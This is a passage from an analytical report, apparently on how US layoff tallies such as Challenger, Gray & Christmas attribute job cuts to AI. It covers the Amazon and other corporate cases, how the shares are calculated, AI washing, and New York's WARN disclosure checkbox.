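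Galetti's memo is compatible with a third explanation, that Amazon wanted the money for AI. Michigan Public's *Amazon lays off thousands of corporate workers* (2025) described the company as trying to slim down while spending heavily on the AI race. According to Oman Observer, most analysts believe Amazon cut jobs to free up money for AI investment. Galetti's remark about shifting resources to big bets would fit this explanation, but Jassy's denial that the cuts were financially driven counts against it. An outsider can't settle the question without knowing what Amazon would have done if it had spent less on AI.

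On 3 November, four days after the call, Bloomberg's *Job Cuts From Amazon to Target Flash Warning for US Labor Market* (2025) gave AI as Amazon's explanation for its 14,000 cuts, despite Jassy's denial. John Challenger, chief executive of the firm that compiles the tally, also linked the announcement to AI. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Amazon was presenting itself as a leader in the technology: "We're cutting-edge technology and we have to be there."

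In early 2024, UPS's chief executive, Carol Tomé, said that new technologies, including AI, had helped make the largest layoffs in the company's history possible. For example, machine learning let salespeople write proposals without asking pricing experts. According to Fortune (2024), a UPS spokesperson later said that AI wasn't replacing workers and denied that executives had explicitly connected it with the layoffs. AI could have contributed to the layoffs without replacing workers if it saved some of the experts' time but couldn't do their whole job, and a tally with one reason per cut can't record that partial role.

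### How the tally counted Amazon

Challenger, Gray & Christmas hasn't published how it classified Amazon's cuts or how many it counted, but its totals make one answer much more likely than the others.

Only two industries, Warehousing and Technology, had enough cuts in October 2025 to include Amazon's 14,000. UPS seems to account for almost all of the Warehousing cuts, so Amazon's must be in Technology, which had 33,281. Industries other than tech had only about 4,000 AI cuts in the whole year, so at least 27,000 of October's 31,039 AI cuts must have been at tech companies. That leaves about 6,000 tech cuts for all other reasons combined, which is fewer than Amazon's 14,000. Unless the firm divided Amazon's cuts among several industries, it must have filed most or all of them under AI.

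"Restructuring" would have matched Galetti's main explanation better, but the whole category had just 7,588 cuts that month.

The number is less certain. The day before Galetti's memo, Reuters reported, citing anonymous sources, that Amazon might cut up to 30,000 corporate jobs. Retail Dive asked Amazon about that figure, and the company declined to comment. When the October tally came out, John Challenger spoke of "potentially 30,000 from Amazon", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Layoffs rise to recession-like levels through October, new report says* (2025). He was describing the size of the layoffs under discussion and didn't say which figure his firm had used.

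The larger number fits the tables better:

| October 2025 | Published total | Left over if Amazon was 14,000 | Left over if Amazon was 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cuts | 31,039 | 17,039 | 1,039 |
| Technology cuts | 33,281 | 19,281 | 3,281 |
| Cuts in Washington state | 40,108 | 26,108 | 10,108 |

The columns assume that the firm attributed all of Amazon's cuts to AI and assigned them to its home state. Washington had averaged about 4,200 cuts a month over the previous nine months, and the whole tech industry had announced 5,639 in September. If the firm used 14,000 for Amazon, other tech companies must have blamed AI for about 13,000 more cuts in October, and other Washington employers must have announced far more cuts than usual. Both are possible. Marketplace listed Amazon at 14,000 in its story on the October count, but Amazon had announced that same number, so the story doesn't show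 what the firm entered. The firm's figure remains unknown, though 30,000 looks more likely than 14,000.

If the firm did use 30,000, it counted 16,000 jobs that Amazon hadn't yet announced. The rumour later proved accurate, and Amazon (2026) explained that the 16,000 cuts of January 2026 came from teams that hadn't finished their reorganisation in October. But the firm dates cuts by announcement, so those 16,000 belonged in 2026. It would have had to leave them out of its January count to avoid counting them twice.

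Amazon therefore accounts for either about a quarter or more than half of the AI cuts in the brief's 11 months, so reclassifying its cuts would noticeably lower the AI share. Its share was even larger in October, at either 45% or nearly all of that month's AI cuts. Amazon was almost certainly the largest contributor to October's AI count, although its chief executive had said a week before the tally came out that the company's cuts weren't really about AI. CFO Dive still attributed part of October's increase in job cuts to "artificial intelligence-driven automation."

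The firm could defend the classification, since it records stated reasons and Galetti mentioned AI in the announcement. Jassy's denial came later, in answer to a question. But a reader who takes the AI count as the number of jobs that software took over will be badly misled about its largest case.

### Salesforce, Chegg and Klarna

Of the well-known cases from 2025, the software company Salesforce comes closest to AI replacing workers. It cut about 4,000 jobs, which BBC's *The AI job cuts are here* identifies as customer service roles. Chief executive Marc Benioff said over the summer that AI was doing 50% of the company's work, and later said on a podcast that he needed "less heads".

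Salesforce's chief executive named a particular kind of work, which is better evidence than a memo about a changing world. But it is only his account, and Salesforce sells AI agents for customer service, so he was also describing one of its products. The 50% figure also can't measure how many jobs AI could replace, because Salesforce cut far less than half of its staff. Better evidence would be the number of customer requests that software resolved without human help before and after the cuts, and confirmation that contractors hadn't taken over the rest.

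Chegg, an online education company, announced in October 2025 that it would cut 45% of its workforce, citing the "new realities of AI" and reduced traffic from Google. Chegg sells help with coursework, and a student who can ask a chatbot has less reason to pay for it. Fewer people wanted what Chegg's employees produced, whether or not the company had software that could do their work.

In one sense Chegg is a clearer case of AI displacing workers than Amazon, because another company's software now provides some of the help that students used to buy from Chegg. Economists should count these losses when studying how AI affects employment, but not when studying whether companies are automating their own offices. The AI code can't serve both purposes. If Chegg had blamed falling demand without mentioning AI, its cuts would probably have gone under a different reason.

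The brief cited Klarna, a payments company that partly reversed its job cuts. Klarna's expectations proved partly wrong because the software could handle some of the work, but not well enough to justify all the cuts.

The brief's figure of 700 job cuts may come from Klarna's 2024 claim that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. That claim was about the assistant's capacity and doesn't mean that Klarna dismissed 700 people. Klarna is also Swedish, and it isn't clear that any of the 700 worked in the United States.

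Klarna's cuts almost certainly aren't among the 54,694. The tally covers US-based employers, and Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* (2026), an unofficial tracker, dates the cuts to 2022–2024 and the reversal to 2025. The brief could reasonably use Klarna to show that companies sometimes overestimate AI, but the case doesn't show how many of the US cuts were mistakes. If a US employer cut 700 jobs because of AI and later refilled 300 of them, the new jobs might appear in the tallying firm's separate count of hiring plans, but the AI count would probably still include all 700.

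## How the one-in-twenty share is calculated

The AI share is the number of job cuts that Challenger, Gray & Christmas filed under AI divided by all the cuts in its tally. For January to November 2025, that is 54,694 out of 1,170,821, which is 4.67%, or about one cut in 21.

Both numbers are counts of jobs, so one plan to cut 10,000 jobs has the same weight as 100 plans to cut 100 each. Published descriptions sometimes make this unclear. KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, wrote that employers had cited AI for 17,375 "layoff announcements" through September 2025, and Blumenfeld used a similar phrase in the firm's report for November. The firm tracks only a few hundred plans a month, so employers can't have made that many announcements. The share of plans that mention AI may be quite different from the share of jobs, but outsiders can't calculate it because the monthly reports don't break down the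 number of plans by reason.

### 4.5% or 4.7%

The 11-month share is 4.7%, while Fortune and other outlets reported 4.5% from the brief. The full-year share is 4.5% (54,836 divided by 1,206,374), but Challenger, Gray & Christmas published the December figures the day after the brief came out, so Oxford Economics wouldn't normally have had them.

Press accounts of the brief don't explain the mismatch, so the following explanations are guesses. Oxford Economics may have rounded to the nearest half percentage point, which would turn 4.67% into "about 4.5%". Or it may have divided by a different total, since any total between roughly 1.20 million and 1.23 million would give 4.5%.

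The gap of about 2,000 job cuts is too small to affect the brief's argument, because both versions round to one in twenty. Decisions about which cuts to count make a much larger difference.

### Which cuts belong in the calculation

Two categories in the firm's table of reasons could reasonably go elsewhere. DOGE cuts and their downstream effects on organisations that lost federal funding make up 26% of the 2025 total, and a reader might want to leave them out. "Technological Update (possibly AI)" sits outside the AI count, and a reader might want to put it in. The full-year figures give these results:

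| Full year 2025 | AI cuts | All cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 54,836 | 1,206,374 | 4.5% |
| Without DOGE cuts and their downstream effects | 54,836 | 891,645 | 6.1% |
| With "Technological Update" counted as AI | 75,055 | 1,206,374 | 6.2% |
| With both changes | 75,055 | 891,645 | 8.4% |

The DOGE cuts belong in the total if the question is what share of all announced job cuts employers blamed on AI. The brief, however, is about whether firms were replacing workers with AI, which has little to do with the federal government's decision to shrink. Without the DOGE cuts, companies would have blamed AI for just as many job cuts, but the published share would have been about a third higher. The share excluding them, 6.1%, is therefore the better figure for the brief's question, although it is still small enough to support the brief's conclusion.

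The DOGE label doesn't perfectly identify which cuts to remove. It covers some contractors as well as federal staff, but federal workers account for 289,363 of the 293,753 DOGE cuts in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *September Job Cuts Fall 37% From August* (2025). The firm also lists 9,058 cuts for the year under a separate reason, "Federal Cuts/Shutdown". Removing those too would raise the share from 6.1% to 6.2%.

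Some of the DOGE cuts never took effect or didn't last. In September the firm found 5,656 rescinded layoffs and attempts to rehire dismissed workers at eight federal agencies. It added these to its count of hiring plans and left the original cuts in the total. Subtracting them would change the AI share by only a few hundredths of a percentage point.

The case for adding "Technological Update" is weaker because nobody outside the firm knows how much of it was AI. The firm labels the category "possibly AI" in its table but writes in the text of the September report that these updates "likely include" it. AI's share is therefore between 4.5%, if none of the category's 20,219 cuts were due to AI, and 6.2%, if all of them were. Excluding the DOGE cuts raises that range to between 6.1% and 8.4%.

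### How much came from October

The annual share gives the impression that employers blamed AI for about one cut in twenty throughout 2025. In fact they rarely mentioned it until September, and more than half of the year's AI cuts came in October:

| 2025 | AI cuts | All cuts | AI share for the period | AI share for the year to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to August | 10,375 | 892,362 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
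| September | 7,000 | 54,064 | 13% | 1.8% |
| October | 31,039 | 153,074 | 20% | 4.4% |
| November | 6,280 | 71,321 | 9% | 4.7% |
| December | 142 | 35,553 | 0.4% | 4.5% |

October accounted for 57% of the year's AI cuts. Oxford Economics would have reported a share of 1.8%, or about one cut in 54, if it had used the figures through September. Three months later the share was more than twice as high. AI's real effect on employment is unlikely to have grown that quickly.

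AI's share was low early in the year because employers weren't citing AI much, not because of the DOGE cuts. Excluding those cuts and their downstream effects would raise the share for January to August from 1.2% to only 1.8%.

September's figure is also a round 7,000. The sum of many separate plans would rarely end in three zeros, so the figure probably comes from one plan or a few, each with a rounded number of jobs.

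Amazon's layoffs probably made up the largest part of October's AI count, as either 14,000 or 30,000 cuts, although the company's chief executive denied that AI drove them. If the firm had filed them under "Restructuring" instead, the total number of cuts would have stayed the same, but the AI share would have changed as follows:

| If Amazon's cuts had gone under another reason | AI share, October 2025 | AI share, January to November 2025 |
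|---|---|---|
| As published | 20% | 4.7% |
| Amazon entered as 14,000 | 11% | 3.5% |
| Amazon entered as 30,000 | 0.7% | 2.1% |

A third possibility is that Amazon's cuts were correctly attributed to AI but overstated at 30,000, because Amazon had announced only 14,000 at the time. Removing the extra 16,000 from both the AI count and the total would leave an 11-month share of 3.4%.

Each of these results is a better estimate than the published one only if its assumption is true, but together they show that the share is sensitive to these assumptions. Moving Amazon's layoffs to another category could lower it by 1.2 or 2.6 percentage points, while removing more than 300,000 DOGE cuts from the same 11 months would raise it by 1.7 points. A careful reader could get a share anywhere from about 2% to more than 8% from the same tally, depending on how they treat Amazon, DOGE and "Technological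 Update".

In *There are Growing Signs of Weakness in the US Job Market* (2025), Goldman Sachs economists suspected that October's total partially double-counted an announcement of warehouse layoffs. The published summary doesn't name the employer, but the description fits UPS, which announced the same 20,000 job cuts twice. Removing those 20,000 from the total would raise October's AI share from 20% to 23%.

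### The rise to 21% in 2026

Employers blamed AI for 142,393 of the 692,510 job cuts they announced from January to November 2026, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). That is 21%, more than four times the share for the same months of 2025, which was about one in twenty.

Two things changed at once. The number of AI-attributed cuts rose to 2.6 times its 2025 level, and the total number of cuts fell by 41%. A fall in the total raises the share even if employers blame AI for no additional jobs. Changing one number at a time separates the two effects:

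| January to November | AI cuts | All cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, as published | 54,694 | 1,170,821 | 4.7% |
| Only the total changes | 54,694 | 692,510 | 7.9% |
| Only the AI cuts change | 142,393 | 1,170,821 | 12.2% |
| 2026, as published | 142,393 | 692,510 | 20.6% |

The increase in AI cuts had the larger effect, raising the share by a factor of 2.6. The smaller total raised it by a further factor of 1.7, for a combined factor of 4.4.

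Government job cuts fell by 92%, to 23,794, Blumenfeld reports, and that drop accounts for 59% of the decline in total cuts. Retail accounts for another 15%. If government is excluded from both years, and none of its cuts were attributed to AI, AI's share rises from 6.3% to 21%, more than tripling rather than more than quadrupling as it does with government included.

A comparison with 2024 avoids the DOGE problem almost entirely. Employers announced 722,566 cuts in the first 11 months of 2024, only slightly more than in the same months of 2026. The firm's AI count for 2023 and 2024 combined was 16,989, of which 3,900 came in May 2023, so the 2024 count can't have been much above 13,000. The number of cuts that employers blame on AI, whatever they mean by that, has therefore risen more than tenfold in two years, while the total has hardly changed.

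AI's share of announced cuts varies widely from month to month, which the annual figure doesn't show. The share was 7% in January 2026, 25% in March and 26% in April, according to Blumenfeld. In May it reached 40%, with a record 38,579 cuts attributed to AI. By October it had fallen to 3% (1,265 of 43,994 cuts), and in November it was 28% (20,992 of 75,321). A journalist could therefore have accurately reported either 3% or 28%, depending on which of two consecutive months they chose.

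The spring rise came mostly from technology companies, which announced 38,242 cuts in May, their highest monthly total since August 2024. Blumenfeld names technology as the main industry citing AI. Financial technology companies announced another 5,731 cuts, most of them in plans that cited AI. By the end of May, the year's AI count had reached 87,714, or 62% of the total through November.

Andy Challenger said that AI was back as a reason for job cuts in November "after three quiet months", and that consumer product makers and insurers were now citing it too. Human Resources Director identifies Procter & Gamble and the insurer Allstate as two of the companies that cited AI as a factor.

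Procter & Gamble may account for most of November's AI cuts. If Challenger attributed the company's whole plan, apparently about 15,000 cuts, to AI, it made up roughly 70% of the month's AI cuts. If Challenger had listed the plan under any other reason, AI's share would have been about 8% instead of 28%. It is unknown which reason Challenger used, but Challenger's remark about consumer product makers suggests AI. Some of the 20,992 AI cuts must also have come from outside technology and insurance, because companies in those two industries announced only 12,660 cuts for any reason.

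AI also isn't clearly the leading reason for job cuts for the year. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that AI led in March, April and May, but that market and economic conditions have since overtaken it, with 130,531 cuts. That figure appears to run through October, when the AI count was 121,401.

### Goldman Sachs's count

Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs have published a similar number. They counted 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, Lichtenberg reports. Their count includes only layoffs that companies announced and attributed to AI.

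Challenger's AI count since 2023 was 214,218 through November 2026. Limiting it to the same period as Goldman's count means subtracting November's 20,992, which leaves 193,226 through October. The start of the period needs no adjustment because Challenger first used the AI code in May 2023. Goldman's count is therefore about 15,000 higher, a difference of 8%.

Goldman's count probably isn't independent of Challenger's tally. It begins in the same month as the tally's AI code, which would be an odd coincidence if the bank had gathered the announcements itself. The two counts are also close for October 2026, when Goldman had about 1,200 AI layoffs and the tally had 1,265. Goldman also relied on the tally for layoff announcements in November 2025, and 卜's *AI就业冲击已初现裂缝*, a Chinese-language account of a later Goldman report on AI and jobs, cites Challenger data on technology companies that blamed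 AI for layoffs.

But Goldman can't simply have copied the total, because its own figure is different. It may have added announcements that Challenger, Gray & Christmas missed or filed under another reason. The "Technological Update" category doesn't explain the gap, since adding the 20,219 cuts from 2025 alone would overshoot Goldman's figure by about 5,000. Goldman's economists could have found more cases themselves, since they track WARN notices and search the earnings calls of companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, for discussions of layoffs. Lichtenberg doesn't say whether they used either source for the 208,000.

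The difference between the two counts barely changes the share. Challenger's AI count is 6.4% of the about 3.04 million cuts announced from April 2023 through October 2026, and Goldman's would be 6.9%. That total comes from the tally's quarterly table and covers one month more than the AI counts. Even if Goldman had compiled its list from scratch, the agreement would show only that both organisations had interpreted the announcements similarly. An employer that blamed AI for layoffs it would have made anyway would appear in both counts.

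## Whether employers overstate or understate AI's part

Oxford Economics thought the AI count in the Challenger tally was more likely too high than too low, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported, because blaming AI "conveys a more positive message to investors", in a phrase from the brief that Lichtenberg quotes. The firm's case was based on this motive, without any measurement of how often employers act on it. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

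1. Employers choose which reason to give for a job cut.
2. Investors would rather hear about AI than about weak demand or past overhiring.
3. Some employers therefore blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.
4. Few employers do the opposite and give another reason for cuts that AI caused.

The first three premises suggest that the AI count includes some cuts that don't belong there. They don't show that the count is too high overall, because employers may also have filed AI-driven cuts under other reasons. The conclusion that the count is too high depends on the fourth premise, and press accounts of the brief mention no evidence for it.

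### Who chooses the reason

Staff at Challenger, Gray & Christmas decide how to code employers' statements about layoffs, so the firm's count of layoffs caused by AI can be too high even if no employer falsely blamed AI ("AI washing"). This may have happened with Amazon's October 2025 layoffs, which the firm apparently filed under AI although Amazon's chief executive denied that AI drove them.

An employer who wants to sound forward-looking also doesn't have to mention AI. Martha Gimbel, head of the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, thinks chief executives use AI as a scapegoat to avoid telling investors that they struggled with tariffs, falling immigration and uncertain policy. *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes her imitation of such an executive, who says that the world is changing quickly and that the company will "rightsize"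 and invest, but never mentions AI. If a real chief executive said this, Challenger's staff would probably file the cuts under "Restructuring", and the AI count wouldn't change.

### Whether investors reward the AI story

The best evidence on share prices goes against Oxford Economics' brief. Goldman Sachs analysts compared public companies' recent layoff announcements with their earnings reports and share prices, and found that the increase in announcements came mainly from companies that gave harmless-sounding reasons, such as restructuring driven by automation. Investors used to welcome such news, but this time the companies' shares fell by an average of 2%, and by more at companies that cited restructuring (Clifford, 2025, *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising*).

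The analysts concluded that investors didn't believe the companies. Compared with others in their industries, the companies announcing layoffs had faster growth in capital spending, debt and interest costs, and slower growth in profits. They may have needed to save money and preferred not to say so. These findings support the brief's suggestion that companies have other motives for citing AI, but undermine its claim that citing AI wins over investors.

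Goldman's average fall of 2% doesn't show whether blaming AI helps a company's share price. The shares might have fallen 5% if the company had admitted to weak demand, in which case blaming automation was still worthwhile. The average can't be compared with that alternative because a company never announces the same layoff twice with different reasons.

Alternatively, some of these companies may have cut jobs to help pay for capital spending on AI, in which case AI was a real reason for the layoffs.

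A later count of share prices is less informative. CNBC followed 23 companies that had linked layoffs to AI and found that 13 were trading below their announcement-day price by 15 May 2026, down about 25% on average, according to Briefs.co's *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026). But 13 out of 23 is close to the half expected by chance, and the average leaves out the companies whose shares rose. The comparison also doesn't adjust for how the rest of the market moved or how long ago each company made its announcement.

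The argument can hold even if investors don't reward companies for crediting AI, because executives only have to expect that they will. The management professor Peter Cappelli told Lichtenberg that companies credit AI because "that's what they think investors want to hear". Companies may have other audiences too. Clifford quotes her Fortune colleague Geoff Colvin, who wrote that having fewer employees was becoming a "badge of honor" among the chief executives of large companies.

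If executives blamed AI mainly to lift their share prices, though, they should have stopped once investors stopped rewarding it. Instead, employers attributed 2.6 times as many job cuts to AI in January to November 2026 as in the same months of 2025. Executives may have been slow to notice that investors' reactions had changed, or other explanations for the cuts may sound even worse. AI may also have actually driven more of their decisions.

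### How managers say they explain layoffs

Writers on AI washing most like to cite a survey by the careers site Resume.org, which polled 1,000 US hiring managers in December 2025, according to People Managing People, a publication for managers. NJBIA, a New Jersey business association, reports that 59% of the managers said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than financial constraints.

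This is direct evidence that the motive exists, but it can't be used to correct the tally. A manager can emphasise AI without inventing its role, by truthfully stressing one cause out of three. The question also covered hiring freezes, which don't cut existing jobs, and hiring managers don't usually write the announcements that Challenger's staff read.

The 59% is also hard to reconcile with the tally. If most employers publicly blamed AI whenever they cut jobs, AI's share of announced cuts in 2025 would have been far above the tally's 4.5%. In December, the month of the survey, AI's share was only 0.4%. Unless the managers exaggerated, they must mostly emphasize AI in conversations with staff, boards or clients that the tally doesn't capture.

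In a less-noticed result from the same Resume.org survey, 17% of answers gave AI or automation as the main reason for layoffs in 2026, 17% gave reorganisation and 15% gave budget constraints, according to Conffab's *The Great Turnover* (2026). Managers had little reason to impress investors in such a survey, and their 17% is fairly close to AI's 21% share of the cuts that employers announced from January to November 2026. The match may be luck, since one figure counts managers' answers and the other counts jobs, but it gives no sign that employers' public statements exaggerate AI's part several times over. However, only 9% of the managers said that AI had fully replaced any roles.

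A Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives around the world, also from December 2025, helps explain how both could be true. Over 600 said they had made layoffs in anticipation of what AI would be able to do, while only 2% had made large layoffs because of what it was already doing, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. Another 29% had slowed hiring in anticipation. The 2% leaves out smaller layoffs, so it understates how many companies had cut any jobs because of AI already in use.

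Job cuts aren't AI washing if executives made them because they expected AI to do the work. The executives may be wrong about the technology, but they are telling the truth about why they cut the jobs.

The research firm Forrester argued in a January 2026 report that many companies announcing AI layoffs had no mature, tested AI applications ready to fill the roles, and called this AI washing. Asking whether an application exists is useful because the answer doesn't depend on anyone's motives. But a company without one may be using AI as an excuse, or may sincerely expect to have the software next year, and Forrester didn't separate the two cases.

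Commentators also cite national data as evidence of AI washing, but these data are too broad to test employers' reasons for cutting jobs. The Yale Budget Lab found no major disruption in the US labour market as a whole, and Oxford Economics pointed out that productivity growth wasn't accelerating. Both findings count against mass replacement. But the tally's 54,694 AI cuts averaged about 5,000 a month over the brief's 11 months, while at least 1.5 million people in the US lose their jobs in a typical month. National statistics would look much the same whether AI had really replaced workers in all of those cuts or in none.

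At least one finding suggests that companies' talk about AI corresponds to real differences in hiring. Goldman economist Ronnie Walker analysed third-quarter 2025 earnings commentary from nearly all the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. According to Fortune (2025), companies that had discussed AI in connection with their workforce had cut their job openings more sharply that year than others. This doesn't prove that AI caused the cuts, because a struggling company might also cut its openings and then talk about AI to distract from its problems.

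### AI-driven cuts under other reasons

The tally has so many more cuts outside the AI category than inside it that a small rate of hiding can cancel out a large rate of washing. The table shows how much hiding it would take:

| If AI didn't cause this portion of the AI-attributed cuts | Portion of other cuts AI must have caused to cancel the error, Jan–Nov 2025 | The same, without DOGE cuts and their downstream effects | The same, Jan–Nov 2026 |
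|---|---|---|---|
| a quarter | 1.2% | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| half | 2.5% | 3.4% | 13% |
| all | 4.9% | 6.8% | 26% |

If half of the AI-attributed cuts in the brief's period had nothing to do with AI, the count would still be too low as long as AI caused more than one in 30 of the remaining cuts outside the DOGE categories. Nobody has measured this rate, but 3% or 4% seems plausible. The brief's claim is easier to defend for 2026, because employers now blame AI so often that unreported cases would have to be much more common to outnumber the false ones.

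Employers have reasons to keep quiet about AI. A Reuters/Ipsos poll from August 2025, which Rogelberg cites, found that 71% of Americans feared AI would put people out of work permanently. Customers may dislike a company that confirms the fear. Staff who survive an AI layoff may worry about who will be cut next, and they are often the people the company needs to make the new software work. UPS backed away from its chief executive's remarks about AI and layoffs.

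Politicians are also looking for examples of job losses caused by AI. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, says AI "is already replacing American workers" and cites forecasts that it could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years, according to Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*. He might name a company in a speech if it publicly attributed 5,000 layoffs to AI.

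The tally's categories make it easy for employers to be vague about why they cut jobs. "Restructuring" and "Cost-Cutting" together accounted for 215,003 cuts in 2025. If AI caused one in eight of these, the total caused by AI would be no lower than reported even if half of the year's AI-attributed cuts had other causes. Employers need not intend to deceive anyone, since a company that reorganises a department around new software may sincerely call it a restructuring.

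In a survey reported by People Matters, an HR publication, 66% of Gen Z respondents, 52% of millennials and 46% of Gen X thought automation had contributed to their layoff. Respectively, 39%, 31% and 25% suspected this although nobody had told them AI was involved. Their employers most often cited cost-cutting. Dismissed workers rarely see the budget, so their suspicions are weak evidence of hidden AI cuts. But the difference between the two sets of figures implies that at least a fifth of respondents in each generation had heard from their employer that AI played a part, which is several times AI's share of announced cuts in 2025. Either the survey attracted people with AI stories, or employers mention AI to their staff more often than the tally of announced cuts shows.

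The count is probably too high if it is meant to measure jobs that working software had taken over by 2025, because so many executives describe their cuts as bets on future AI and the largest case, Amazon, doesn't seem to fit. It could easily be too low if it is meant to include every cut in which AI played any real part, such as those made to free up money for AI or because customers had left for chatbots. Oxford Economics was asking about replacement, so its suspicion was reasonable.

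### New York's empty checkbox

In January 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul told New York State's labour department to collect more information from employers that file WARN notices. Since March 2025 the form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). Employers that tick it must also name the technology.

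In the checkbox's first year, New York received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers, and none listed AI as the reason, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*. HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) noted that the filers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which had discussed adopting AI tools. Giella gave the same first-year result in December 2026 but no newer count.

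Companies attribute a larger share of layoffs to AI when they talk to investors than they do in New York's layoff notices. Fortune reported that, by Goldman's measure, just over 15% of the layoffs companies discussed in their third-quarter 2025 earnings were AI-related. The Challenger tally gives 17% for October and November combined, when most companies hold those earnings calls. If New York's employers had blamed AI for even 4.5% of the jobs in their notices, the forms would have shown about 1,300 workers.

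Some commentators would say this exposes AI washing, with employers talking about AI to investors but giving ordinary reasons on the WARN form, such as economic circumstances, a lost contract, bankruptcy or relocation. The notice goes to a state agency, so a company has little to gain by boasting in it. Amazon left the box blank, which is consistent with what its chief executive said about the October layoffs and makes the tally's apparent decision to count them under AI look less justified.

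Employers may instead be hiding AI's role from the state. The notices are public, so unions and reporters can search them for the first company to admit replacing New Yorkers with software, and an employer can easily avoid being that company by leaving the box blank.

The form's design makes it hard to choose between these readings. A blank box could mean that AI played no part or that the employer skipped the question. Lawyers disagree about whether employers have to answer it. Gutstein and Uddin (2025) call the checkbox mandatory, but the state never amended the underlying statute, so employers may think it is optional (National Law Review). They may also be unsure what counts as automation, or whether AI has to be the only cause. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until there is clear guidance.

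An employer could also honestly leave the box blank if it cut jobs to pay for AI or because it lost customers to chatbots, since technology arguably didn't contribute to those layoffs in the sense meant on the form.

Employers don't have to file the form for small layoffs. New York requires a notice from employers with at least 50 full-time employees when they lay off 250 of them, or at least 25 if those make up a third of the staff at one site, according to the human resources association SHRM. TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the New York State Nurses Association blamed AI for layoffs at Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx. Even if the union is right, 12 nurses are too few to require a notice.

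Zero out of 162 employers is also less conclusive than it sounds. If each employer had a 1% chance of ticking the box, the chance that none would tick it is about one in five. At 2% each, it is about one in 26. So the real rate is probably below 2% of employers, but that doesn't contradict the tally, because a few huge plans may account for most of its AI-attributed jobs. Many of those jobs were at technology companies on the West Coast, and the tally seems to have recorded Amazon's layoffs under Washington state.

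### Records that could check a stated reason

From the mid-1990s until 2013, the BLS collected official statistics on the reasons for large layoffs in the United States through its Mass Layoff Statistics programme. The programme recorded a mass layoff when at least 50 workers from one establishment filed new claims for unemployment benefit within five weeks. If the layoff lasted more than 30 days, staff asked the employer how many people it had dismissed and why. Automation was one of the possible reasons. The BLS ended the programme because of federal budget cuts.

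Such a programme would avoid several of the tally's problems. It wouldn't count job cuts planned for 2030 or the removal of vacant posts, and a layoff announced twice would produce only one set of unemployment claims. Employers also gave their reasons to statisticians who published only totals, so they couldn't use their answers to impress investors and had less reason to fear public anger. However, the programme relied on the employer's word for the reason and, like WARN notices, missed small layoffs.

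Congress is considering a different approach, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Hawley introduced with the Virginia Democrat Mark Warner. The bill would require major companies and federal agencies to report their AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would compile them in a public report, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025). Warner also wants the data to show which workers companies retrain and where new jobs appear.

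The bill hasn't become law. Hawley introduced it on 5 November 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, according to the page for the U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025). Three House members from both parties introduced a House version in June 2026, and Giella still described the legislation as pending on 3 December. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. It also has competition, since GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on the subject introduced in the year to mid-March 2026.

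States have moved faster. California's governor signed a law on 30 September 2026 that requires employers to disclose more in layoff notices when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. The law takes effect in July 2027, Giella reports, and the state will publish a quarterly summary. California has many of the technology companies that blame AI most often, so its notices should be a much better test than New York's. Connecticut's similar requirement took effect in October 2026.

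New York's legislature has passed a more ambitious bill, the AI Labor Information Act. It would require publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year how many workers AI had displaced, how many hours it had cut or added, and how many positions they had left unfilled because of it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Unfilled positions matter because 45% of the managers in the Resume.org survey said AI had partly reduced their need for new hires, and a company that stops replacing people who leave may never announce a job cut. Lawmakers were still pressing Hochul to act on the legislation in early September, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026).

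All of these measures would rely on employers to judge what AI had caused. Another New York proposal, the "automation displacement protection act", would collect facts that outsiders could check. Employers would have to describe the tasks they planned to automate and name the supplier of the AI system, National Law Review reports. An investigator could check a year later whether the system was doing those tasks or the company had hired contractors to do them.

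But the same proposal would make it expensive for employers to admit that AI caused a layoff. Workers displaced "in whole or in substantial part" by automation would get a 90-day transition period with continued employment, equivalent wages or retraining. An employer could avoid that cost by claiming that AI's part wasn't substantial. Civil penalties of up to $10,000 a day for wilful violations might deter false claims, though the state would first have to prove what caused the layoff.

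## What the tally says about jobs lost in the whole economy

The brief compares AI-attributed cuts with the 1.5 million to 1.8 million US workers who lose their jobs in a typical month. The comparison gives a fair idea of scale, but it can't show how many of those job losses AI caused. The tally covers few of those losses, and it misses most of the ways an employer can operate with fewer people.

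### Announced cuts and official layoffs

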